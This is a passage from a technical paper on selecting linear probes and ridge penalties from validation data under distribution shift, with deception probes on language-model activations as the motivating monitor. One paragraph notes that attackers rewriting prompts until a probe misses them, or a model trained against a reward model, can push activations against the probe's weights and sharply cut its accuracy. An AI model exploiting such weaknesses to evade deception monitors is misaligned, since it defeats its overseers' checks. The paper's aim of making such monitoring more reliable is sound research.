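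Grouping also reduces the number of independent examples the developer has. Suppose a probe scores every token in 1,000 independent prompts of 200 tokens each. The tokens within a prompt are not independent, but the average loss within a prompt is a single number between 0 and 1, and these averages are independent across prompts. The correct $n$ in the finite-candidate bound is therefore 1,000, which gives a regret of at most 0.129 for 100 candidates. Using all 200,000 tokens as $n$ would wrongly give 0.009. If the prompts come from 50 scenarios, $n$ is 50, and the bound of 0.58 is almost uninformative.

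### The optimism of the winning score

Even with independent examples, the winner's validation score is on average better than its true performance. Suppose 100 probes all have a true error of 10% and their validation errors on 1,000 examples vary independently. Each validation error has a standard error of 0.95 points. The lowest of the 100 is on average 2.5 standard errors below the true error, so the winner appears to have an error of about 7.6%. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gap between apparent and true error.

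Cory-Wright and Gómez collect three extreme cases from earlier work:

- On a sonar classification task, leave-one-out cross-validation selected a classifier with a validation error of 3% and a test error of 25%.
- A kernel classifier tuned on 64 validation examples had a validation error of about 4% and a test error of about 20%.
- On data with random labels, the best of 100,000 classifiers had an average leave-one-out error of 16.8%, while its test error was 50%.

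No classifier could beat chance on random labels, so the regret was zero, but anyone who believed the score would have deployed a classifier no better than guessing.

The five probes that Wiryadi selected show a smaller and less consistent gap. Their AUROCs averaged 0.840 in cross-validation and 0.814 on 152 held-out functions. The largest drop, for the model Devstral-Small, was from 0.846 to 0.771, while two probes scored slightly higher on the held-out functions. An AUROC near 0.8 on so few examples has a standard error of almost 0.04, and the held-out functions come from other repositories, so selection explains at most part of the drop.

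Nested cross-validation gives a less biased estimate of test error. An outer loop sets one fold aside, repeats the entire selection on the remaining data, and tests the selected model on the held-out fold. In experiments by Cory-Wright and Gómez, the error estimate from ordinary cross-validation was 12.3% below the test error for sparse regression and 10.3% below it for decision trees. With their nested procedure, the estimates were 5.8% and 0.2% above the test error.

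Reusing one validation set also weakens the guarantee on regret. The finite-candidate bound requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the validation data, but developers often design the next probe after seeing how the last one scored. Suppose they try 100 probes in sequence, and each new design depends only on whether each earlier probe beat the best one before it. Different validation data would have led to different designs, and the number of probes they might have tried is almost $2^{100}$. The bound must cover all of these, which raises it from 0.129 to 0.38 with 1,000 examples. A fresh test set, used once after the final choice, gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen probe's error but does not improve the choice.

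## When the validation ranking survives a change of distribution

When the validation distribution $V$ differs from the deployment distribution $Q$, the bounds derived so far limit the chosen candidate's regret on $V$ but not on $Q$. Bounding its regret on $Q$ requires an assumption about how the candidates' risks on the two distributions are related.

### A regret bound with two parts

Suppose that deployment risk is close to an increasing linear function of validation risk. For every candidate $f_j$,

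$$R_Q(f_j) = c + a\,R_V(f_j) + e_j, \qquad a>0, \quad |e_j| \le \varepsilon ,$$

and the estimate of $R_V(f_j)$ from held-out data is within $\eta$ of the true value. Subtracting the equation for the oracle from the equation for the chosen candidate gives

$$\text{regret} = a\big[R_V(f_{\hat\jmath}) - R_V(f_{j^*})\big] + e_{\hat\jmath} - e_{j^*} .$$

The constant $c$ cancels. The chosen candidate has the lowest estimated risk on $V$, so its true risk on $V$ exceeds the oracle's by at most $2\eta$, as it did for a fixed list. The last two terms differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Therefore

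$$\text{regret} \le 2a\eta + 2\varepsilon .$$

More validation data reduce $\eta$ but not $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ depends only on the candidates and the two distributions. The table shows the bound for 100 candidates at 95% confidence, with $a = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

| Validation examples | $2a\eta$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.193 | 0.060 | 0.253 |
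| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.121 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.066 |

Past 10,000 examples, most of what remains is the part that labelling cannot remove.

By the same algebra, two candidates keep their order in deployment if their validation risks differ by more than $2\varepsilon/a$, which is 0.04 here. Probes with validation errors of 5% and 10% cannot swap places, but probes at 5% and 8% can. The same bound holds if the straight line is replaced by any increasing curve whose slope never exceeds $a$.

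### Ordered models and close distributions

Because $c$ cancels, even a large drop in scores does no harm if their order stays the same. For example, when researchers repeated the original collection procedure to build a second test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, classifiers' accuracies fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the new accuracies were almost a linear function of the old ones. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains this with two conditions.

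The models must be ordered, which means that whenever a less accurate model is right on an example from $V$, every more accurate model is right too. The distributions must also be close in a particular sense. Take any three models and a pattern of results, such as "the first is right and the other two are wrong". If the pattern has probability $p$ on $V$ and $q$ on $Q$, then

$$(1-\kappa_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\kappa_2)\,p + \nu_2 .$$

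This must hold for every pattern except "all right" and "all wrong", which change the three accuracies equally. Mania and Sra measured $\kappa_1 = 0.31$, $\kappa_2 = 0.38$, $\nu_1 = 0.005$ and $\nu_2 = 0.008$ for 66 ImageNet models and the new test set.

Together, the two conditions keep the accuracies close to one line. For ordered models with the ImageNet values and accuracies from 21% to 83%, the theorem allows deviations from the line of up to 10.8 points. The largest observed deviation was 4.4 points, and fitting a slightly curved line instead reduced it to 1 point.

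A line could slope downwards, so selection needs something more: each pair must keep its order. This also follows from the two conditions. Let $g$ be the better model's lead on $V$. If the models are ordered, $g$ is the probability that only the better one is right. That event combines two patterns, one for each result of a third model, so its probability on $Q$ is at least $(1-\kappa_1)g - 2\nu_1$. The opposite event never happens on $V$ and has probability at most $2\nu_2$ on $Q$. The better model therefore stays ahead if

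$$g > \frac{2(\nu_1+\nu_2)}{1-\kappa_1},$$

or 3.8 points with the ImageNet values. Real models are only roughly ordered. For 76% of the ImageNet pairs, the less accurate model alone was right on fewer than 5% of the images, and for no pair did this share reach 9%. At 5%, the same calculation requires a lead of 8.8 points.

Without ordering, the ranking can change even when average accuracy falls only slightly. Mania and Sra construct three classifiers that make their mistakes independently and have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. A shift no larger than the one between the two ImageNet test sets changes these to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The average falls by only 1.8 points, but a developer choosing between the first two would pick the second, which is 7.3 points less accurate than the first after the shift.

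A developer can count the validation prompts that only the worse of two probes classifies correctly. The fewer there are, the closer the better probe comes to being right wherever the worse one is. Checking how closely the validation data match deployment requires labelled examples from deployment.

### A shift in a random direction

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give a different account, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. The labels $y = \pm1$ are equally common. On $V$, the inputs with label $y$ have mean $y\,m$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. On $Q$, the mean vector $m$ becomes $\alpha m + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns an accuracy of 50%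 into 0 and 84% into 1. For a classifier with weights $w$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_V) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{w^\top\Delta}{\|w\|} .$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is the deviation from it, and its size depends on the cosine between $w$ and $\Delta$. In $d$ dimensions, a fixed direction and a random one are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the deviation is at most

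$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}} .$$

With 4,000 activations, $\beta = \sigma$ and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the deviation is at most 0.064 across all 100 candidates at 95% confidence, the same coverage as for the fixed list. For probes near 90% accuracy, this is about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. So $\varepsilon$ is small even though the means have moved by one standard deviation.

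All of this assumes that $\Delta$ is independent of the fitted classifier. If $\Delta$ points in the opposite direction to $w$, the cosine is $-1$ and the same shift lowers the accuracy from 90% to 61%. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models could choose such a direction. Attackers who rewrite prompts until a probe misses them come close to this case, as does a language model trained against a reward model. Pretraining on other data can also break independence, but in a way that helps, if those data contain information about the shift.

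The linear trend also depends on the noise. Adding equal noise in every direction breaks the trend if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With equal noise, a line explained 44% of the variance in the models' probit-transformed accuracies. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, it explained 93%. Language-model activations also vary unevenly, so the result with equal noise may be more relevant to probes.

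### Ridge candidates and the choice of loss

For candidates fitted with a ridge penalty, $\varepsilon$ can be zero. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) considers linear models that share the same features but differ in penalty, training loss or number of examples. Its main result assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that the training inputs vary equally in every direction of a subspace, and that the numbers of features and examples grow together. In the limit, squared error on $Q$ is then exactly a linear function of squared error on $V$, provided the shift does not emphasise directions in which the true coefficients are unusually large or small. In one simulated example the line is $R_Q = 1.56R_V + 0.20$, so every candidate has a higher error in deployment, but the best penalty is the same on both distributions.

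The order of the error rates stays the same even under shifts that do emphasise such directions, but the order of the logistic losses can change. In a simulation by LeJeune and colleagues, a lower logistic loss on $V$ did not always go with a lower one on $Q$, while the error rates kept their order. They conclude that the error rate is the better validation measure. This is a reason to be cautious about selecting probes by validation loss, as Kramár and colleagues do when choosing among seeds.

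### Accuracy on the line

The early evidence that rankings survive came mainly from image classifiers. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on the training distribution and on a shifted one. After a probit transformation, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997 for 1,060 models on a reproduction of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing the penalty, the length of training or the amount of data changed both accuracies but rarely moved a model off the line.

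Validation can rank the best candidates poorly even when $R^2$ across all models is high. Suppose the part of deployment accuracy that the line explains has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and the deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then $R^2$ is 0.99. If a developer considers only strong models, and the standard deviation of the explained part is 1 point among them, $R^2$ falls to 0.5 even though the deviations are the same size. The candidates are now too close together for validation to rank them well.

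The line can also differ between types of model. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 75 models on ImageNet and four shifted datasets. Classifiers trained on images alone followed a different line from models trained on images with text. Some of the models trained with text had lower ImageNet accuracy than some image-only classifiers but did better on the shifted data. A list that mixes such families has a large $\varepsilon$ in the regret bound, even if each family lies exactly on its own line.

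Miller and colleagues reported no dataset on which more accurate models did worse after the shift. Teney, Lin and colleagues then found several (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, 2023). Later work has looked for the causes.

### Weak and negative correlations

Across models, in-distribution accuracy can correlate positively with accuracy on a whole shifted dataset but negatively with accuracy on most of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and measured the correlation on those subsets using models left out of the search.

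On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 for all 71,433 images but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. Models with high in-distribution accuracy must therefore do better on the other images, by enough to outweigh the subset. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 examples had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Some datasets had only small subsets of this kind, such as 250 of 3,929 images in one case.

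The search looked for negative correlations, so we can't infer from its result how often a real deployment would resemble such a subset. But the result does show that $\varepsilon$ can depend heavily on the mix of inputs. A ranking that holds for average traffic may be wrong for the inputs that matter most for monitoring.

The choice of benchmarks may also have made the correlation look more general than it is. A model can rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance. A strong positive correlation should not appear under those conditions, yet most of the popular benchmarks show one. They argue that these benchmarks lack the shifts that would penalise spurious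 features.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data can turn the correlation negative. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and tested them on images without that added correlation. With correct labels, networks that were more accurate before the shift tended to be more accurate after it. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks to fit every training label, the correlation became negative. Among networks that did not fit every label, it was weaker but still positive.

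For example, a linear classifier that fits a wrong label must put weight on irrelevant features, because the features that carry the true signal cannot reproduce that label. Suppose it gives 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.5. The score falls by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5$ on average, enough to reverse the decision on an example that scored 2. With ten such features, the score falls by only 0.5.

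In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, more training data raised accuracy on the original distribution. When 20% of the labels were wrong, it also lowered accuracy after the shift, because the classifier used more of the irrelevant features. The negative correlation between the two accuracies was strongest when the shift pointed directly against the classifier's weights, and it became positive as the shift became perpendicular to them. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' theorem, in which a random shift is nearly perpendicular to the weights.

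Label noise is not necessary for a reversal. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, analyse a regression shift. The best prediction is a shared linear part plus a nonlinear part, $g_V$ in validation and $g_Q$ in deployment. A flexible model learns the linear part and $g_V$, while a linear model learns only the linear part. Under squared error,

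$$R_V(\text{flexible}) - R_V(\text{linear}) = -\mathbb{E}[g_V^2], \qquad R_Q(\text{flexible}) - R_Q(\text{linear}) = \mathbb{E}[g_V^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[g_V g_Q] .$$

The flexible model always does better than the linear model in validation, but it does worse in deployment if $\mathbb{E}[g_Vg_Q]$ is less than half of $\mathbb{E}[g_V^2]$. With $\mathbb{E}[g_V^2] = 0.04$ and $\mathbb{E}[g_Vg_Q] = 0.01$, it is 0.04 better in validation and 0.02 worse in deployment, and more validation data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If the linear part changes instead, the linear model has no such advantage in deployment.

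Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested whether gains from tuning carry over from validation to test data. They applied 12 methods for predicting intervals to seven engineering datasets, with five random seeds, and tuned the settings only on data from the training distribution. Larger validation gains over the default settings predicted larger test gains when the test data came from the same distribution, and also under a mild shift, in which training and test inputs overlapped. Under a hard shift, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any training specimen, the rank correlation between validation and test gains was 0.04, so validation gave almost no guidance on which tuning choices would help.

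One partial check is to measure how often pairs of models agree on $V$ and on $Q$, which requires their predictions but no deployment labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that accuracies on $V$ and $Q$ tend to lie on a line exactly when these agreement rates do, and that the two lines coincide. This pattern is empirical, and the check could mislead if all the candidates rely on the same spurious feature, since they would then agree with each other while being wrong.

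### Ties on the validation data

Underspecification means that the training and validation data do not determine which of several equally good models will work in deployment. Suppose two candidates have the same risk on $V$, but one has $e_j = \varepsilon$ and the other has $e_j = -\varepsilon$, so their deployment risks differ by $2\varepsilon$. A developer cannot tell them apart with any amount of data from $V$, and one who picks the worse candidate has a regret of $2\varepsilon$, equal to the floor in the bound.

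On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Someone choosing among them by validation score alone could have picked a model about 45 points worse than the best. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed alone did not explain it. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

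For linear probes, some ties are exact. Suppose the activations on $V$ occupy only 500 of 4,000 dimensions, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to all of them. The weights $w$ and $w + v$ then give every validation prompt the same score, because $v^\top x = 0$. Their scores can differ in deployment if activations there have a component along $v$. If the training activations lie in the same 500 dimensions, the weights in the other 3,500 depend on the training method. A ridge penalty sets them to zero, while gradient descent without a penalty leaves them at their random initial values.

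## How a change of distribution moves the best ridge penalty

The candidates here are ridge regressions that share their features and training data and differ only in the penalty $\lambda$. Theory gives an exact formula for their deployment risk under a change of distribution. Under the linear relation of LeJeune and colleagues, the best penalty stays the same unless the shift emphasises directions in which the true coefficients are unusually large or small. When it does, the exact formula shows how the best penalty changes.

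### One penalty for several features

Suppose the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, both in the training sample and in deployment. Feature $j$ has variance $s_j$ in training, variance $t_j$ in deployment and true coefficient $\beta_j$, and the outcome has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ training examples, the expected squared error of the fitted coefficient is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2 + \sigma^2 s_j/n}{(s_j+\lambda)^2} .$$

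The first term in the numerator comes from shrinking the coefficient toward zero, and the second comes from noise. The deployment risk is the noise in the deployment outcomes plus the sum of these errors, each multiplied by $t_j$.

The derivative of the error with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{2s_j\,(\lambda\beta_j^2 - \sigma^2/n)}{(s_j+\lambda)^3} ,$$

so the error falls until $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$ and rises afterwards. This optimum does not depend on $t_j$, the only quantity that covariate shift changes. But one penalty has to serve all the features, and the best compromise does depend on the $t_j$. Setting the weighted sum of the derivatives to zero gives

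$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j\beta_j^2}, \qquad w_j = \frac{t_j s_j}{(s_j+\lambda^*)^3} .$$

The best penalty is the noise level divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients. If all the $\beta_j^2$ are equal, the weights cancel and covariate shift does not change the best penalty. If they differ, a shift toward features with small coefficients raises the best penalty, and a shift toward those with large coefficients lowers it.

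Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive the same condition when the distribution does not shift. They work along the principal directions of the data, so the features may be correlated. In their example with ten training points and five features, the best penalty depends on the direction of the true coefficient vector.

Suppose there are two features, with $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, $\sigma^2/n = 0.1$, $\beta_1^2 = 1$ and $\beta_2^2 = 0.1$. Their separate optimal penalties are 0.1 and 1. Without a shift, the best common penalty is 0.182, and a large validation set from the training distribution would select it. The table compares this penalty with the best penalty for each of two shifted distributions. Excess error is the deployment risk minus the noise.

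| Deployment variances | Best penalty | Excess error at the best penalty | Excess error at 0.182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no shift) | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.180 | 0.186 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.526 | 0.131 | 0.152 |

The regret is 0.006 when deployment emphasises the large coefficient and 0.021 when it emphasises the small one. In the second case, the developer's choice has 16% more excess error than the oracle's.

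None of this regret would appear in the AUROC. Both features have the same training variance, so every penalty shrinks both coefficients by the same factor. The penalty affects the AUROC only when the training variances differ, because it then shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones.

Regression shift moves even the separate optima. If the coefficient of a single feature is $\beta$ in training and $\beta_0$ in deployment, with the same sign, the best penalty is

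$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n - s\beta(\beta_0-\beta)}{\beta\beta_0} .$$

With $s = \beta = 1$ and $\sigma^2/n = 0.1$, the best penalty without a shift is 0.1. If the deployment coefficient is 0.5, the best penalty rises to 1.2, because the fit should rely less on a feature that has become less informative. If the deployment coefficient is 2, the best penalty is −0.45. A negative penalty enlarges the fitted coefficient, here from about 1 to about 1.8. The excess error is then 0.36, compared with 1.27 at the penalty that validation would select.

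### The deployment risk in high dimensions

Patil and colleagues extend this calculation to correlated features and to more features than examples. Let $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the covariance matrices of the inputs in training and deployment, $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the outcome on each, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ the variances of what remains. The true relation need not be linear. The assumptions on moments and covariances resemble those of the GCV theorems. As the number of features $p$ and the number of examples $n$ grow with $p/n \to \phi$, the deployment risk approaches the sum of four terms:

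- Bias from shrinkage: $\mu^2\,\beta^\top(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}(\tilde v\,\Sigma+\Sigma_0)(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\beta$
- Variance from noise in the training data: $\sigma^2\tilde v$
- Interaction between shrinkage and regression shift: $2\mu\,\beta^\top(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\Sigma_0(\beta_0-\beta)$
- Error that no penalty can remove: $(\beta_0-\beta)^\top\Sigma_0(\beta_0-\beta)+\sigma_0^2$

Writing $\overline{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the trace divided by $p$, the two constants solve

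$$\mu = \lambda + \phi\,\overline{\mathrm{tr}}\big[\mu\Sigma(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\big], \qquad \tilde v = \frac{\phi\,\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_0\Sigma(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-2}]}{1-\phi\,\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma^2(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-2}]} .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ enters the formula only through the effective penalty $\mu$. With many more examples than features, $\mu$ is close to $\lambda$ and the formula reduces to the one for uncorrelated features. With more features than examples, $\mu$ is positive even when $\lambda = 0$. If the training features are uncorrelated with variance 1, then $\mu = \phi - 1$ at $\lambda = 0$, and the fit retains on average only $1/\phi$ of each coefficient. A probe trained on 4,000 such features and 500 prompts would retain on average one eighth of each coefficient, even with no explicit penalty.

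### The isotropic exception

Proposition 3 of Patil and colleagues generalises the case of equal $\beta_j^2$. A signal is random and isotropic if the coefficients have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have the same variance $\alpha^2/p$ in every direction. Define the signal-to-noise ratio as $\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha^2/\sigma^2$. Under any covariate shift, the penalty with the lowest deployment risk, averaged over such signals, is

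$$\lambda^* = \frac{\phi}{\mathrm{SNR}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,(\alpha^2/p)} .$$

This is the earlier optimum $\sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$ with $\beta_j^2$ replaced by its average. With 4,000 features, 500 examples and a ratio of 4, the optimum is 2 for any pair of covariance matrices. The result also holds for finite samples, with $p/n$ in place of $\phi$.

If the coefficients have a normal prior with equal variances and the noise is normal, ridge regression with this penalty gives the posterior mean of the coefficients. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of every linear combination of the coefficients, including the prediction for any input. Changing how often each input occurs therefore cannot change the best penalty.

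Under these conditions, GCV therefore still selects a nearly optimal penalty for deployment, even though it estimates risk on the training distribution. Its estimate may be far from the deployment risk, which does depend on $\Sigma_0$.

The assumption about the signal also matters when training data come from several sources. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares one ridge fit on all the data with a weighted average of separate fits to each source, when the sources' inputs have different means. If the coefficients are random and isotropic, the optimally tuned single fit always has the lower risk. If they are fixed, the best weights for the average depend on how the source means relate to the coefficients. That relationship is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so the paper gives no equally clean comparison for this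 case.

### When the best penalty is negative

Most software searches only over positive penalties. Theorem 4 of Patil and colleagues says when covariate shift makes this a real restriction for fixed coefficients. With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative. With more features than examples, it is positive if the deployment inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, but it can be negative otherwise. When the training features are uncorrelated with variance 1, a sufficient condition for a negative optimum is

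$$\beta^\top\Sigma_0\beta > \overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_0]\left(\|\beta\|_2^2 + \Big(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2\right) .$$

The left side is the variance of the signal in deployment. The term $\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_0]\,\|\beta\|_2^2$ on the right is the variance the signal would have if deployment inputs varied equally in every direction. The condition holds when deployment inputs vary enough along the direction of the true coefficients, where the implicit shrinkage causes the most error.

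With $\phi = 8$, $\|\beta\|_2^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the variance along that direction must exceed the average variance by 15%. With $\phi = 1.5$, it must be 3.7 times the average, because noise has a much larger effect when the numbers of features and examples are close. Patil and colleagues plot a case with $\phi = 1.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, where neighbouring features are correlated in deployment. The left side is 0.83 and the right side is 0.77. The best penalty is positive on the training distribution and negative in deployment.

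The best ridge penalty can be negative even without covariate shift. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) explains that many weak features together act as an extra positive penalty on the strong ones. For example, with 100 examples, 4,000 uncorrelated features with variance 0.01 add about $4{,}000 \times 0.01/100 = 0.4$ to the penalty on a strong feature. If the best total penalty for that feature is 0.3, $\lambda$ should be about −0.1. However, a sufficiently negative $\lambda$ makes the matrix that ridge regression inverts singular, and the error grows very large near that point.

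Under regression shift, the best penalty can be negative even with fewer features than examples. Theorem 5 gives a sufficient condition for this when the training data are nearly noiseless. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the condition is $\beta^\top\beta_0 > \|\beta\|_2^2$, which means that the projection of the new coefficients $\beta_0$ onto the old coefficients $\beta$ must point in the same direction as $\beta$ and be longer. Doubling every coefficient satisfies this, as in the single-feature example. With more features than examples, the theorem also requires the signal to align with high-variance directions strongly enough that the best penalty is already negative before the shift.

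### An experiment on handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues tested how the best penalty moves on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They turned each image into 1,000 random features and fitted ridge regression on 64 images to predict the digit's value. They then removed more and more digits from only the test data, and averaged the results over 100 training samples.

| Digits removed from the test data | Best penalty |
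|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

The last entry in the original table is positive, although the caption describes a steady movement toward negative values. The paper's appendix confirms that the best penalty "becomes positive again". Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the digit 1 weakens the alignment between the signal and the deployment inputs. The severity of a shift therefore does not predict even whether the best penalty rises or falls.

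The experiment probably combines both kinds of shift. Removing digits changes which images appear and can also change the best linear approximation on the images that remain.

### Tuning without deployment labels

Patil and colleagues study the oracle penalty, the one that minimizes the true deployment risk, and leave open how to choose it from data when the signal is not isotropic. They also prove that, under any combination of covariate and regression shift, more training examples per feature never raise the limiting risk at this penalty, a guarantee that does not hold for a fixed penalty.

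GCV cannot fill the gap, since no correction factor works once the covariance changes, as Atanasov and colleagues showed. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, had already proposed a method that uses unlabelled deployment inputs. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled data into two halves.
2. Fit one candidate for each penalty on one half.
3. Fit a separate model with a very small penalty on the other half, and use it to predict labels for the deployment inputs.
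4. Choose the candidate whose predictions are closest to these pseudo-labels.

The small penalty makes the pseudo-labels noisy but nearly unbiased. This noise largely cancels when candidates are compared, as in Wager's argument, but bias does not. Pseudo-labels from a heavily penalised model would favour candidates that are also too heavily penalised.

Wang proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the selected candidate does about as well as a well-tuned ridge model trained on a smaller number of labelled deployment examples. If the deployment inputs have at most four times the training variance in every direction, 1,000 labelled training examples are at least as useful as 250 from deployment. A simulation shows why the penalty needs retuning. Five sixths of the training inputs fell in one half of an interval, and five sixths of the deployment inputs fell in the other. Of three penalties,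 the middle one was best on the training distribution, with an excess error of 0.013. The smallest was best in deployment, with an excess error of 0.017, compared with 0.024 for the middle one.

In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) extend the method and its guarantee to logistic regression, the usual model for probes. They tested it on 900 raisins of two varieties, each described by only seven features, and split the data so that one feature was distributed differently in training and deployment. The best penalty for deployment was about 100 times *larger* than the best penalty for training. Choosing the penalty by ordinary validation gave a log-loss of 0.502, compared with 0.428 using pseudo-labels and 0.373 using the true deployment labels. Pseudo-labels thus removed more than half of the regret.

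The small penalty in step 3 mattered. In a simulation with 16,000 labelled examples, the selected model's excess error was 0.011 with the best penalty for the pseudo-labelling model, and 0.114 when that penalty was 100 times larger.

Both guarantees hold only under covariate shift, and both methods search only positive penalties. Under regression shift, the risk depends on $\beta_0$, which unlabelled inputs carry no information about. If a deception probe's scores mean something different on a new kind of prompt, the pseudo-labels will still reflect the old relation.

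Other methods change the estimator instead of tuning one penalty. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear transformation of the best estimator for the training distribution achieves the optimal worst-case error in deployment. This transformation can shrink different directions by different amounts, so it avoids the compromise that makes a single penalty sensitive to the shift. Computing it requires the covariance matrices for training and deployment, which a developer could estimate from unlabelled data. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, rescale least-squares predictions to match the mean and variance of the outcome in deployment, which they assume the developer knows. They too assume that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same.

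### Isotropic signals and language-model activations

Whether a developer can ignore covariate shift when tuning a ridge probe depends largely on how close the signal is to isotropic. Patil and colleagues consider random isotropic signals generally unrealistic. In activations, such a signal would have equal squared coefficients in every direction on average, so a direction with 100 times the variance of another would explain about 100 times as much of the variation in the label. But a high-variance direction may reflect the format or length of the prompt and have little to do with deception.

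Whether the signal is isotropic also depends on how the developer scales the features. Suppose two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10 and equal coefficients. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation multiplies its coefficient by the same number, so the squared coefficients then differ by a factor of 100. The signal can be isotropic both before and after standardisation only if all the variances are equal.

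However, the best penalty can stay the same without exact isotropy. In the formula for uncorrelated features, it stays the same whenever the weighted average of the squared coefficients does. A shift that changes the variance of thousands of directions, independently of their coefficients, may leave this average almost unchanged. A shift concentrated in a few directions, such as a move to another language or to much longer prompts, is more likely to change it.

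A developer can partly check whether a change in inputs would move the best penalty by splitting the labelled validation data into groups with different inputs, such as short and long prompts, and finding the best penalty for each. Large differences between these penalties would show that the best penalty is sensitive to the mix of inputs. Similar penalties would be reassuring only for shifts that resemble the differences between the groups.

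## Why a probe that wins on validation data can lose in deployment

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so two linear probes on the same activations can differ in AUROC only if their weights point in different directions. We can use a simple model of the activations to calculate the AUROC of every direction and to find the conditions under which the probe with the higher AUROC on validation data has the lower one in deployment.

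### The AUROC of a direction

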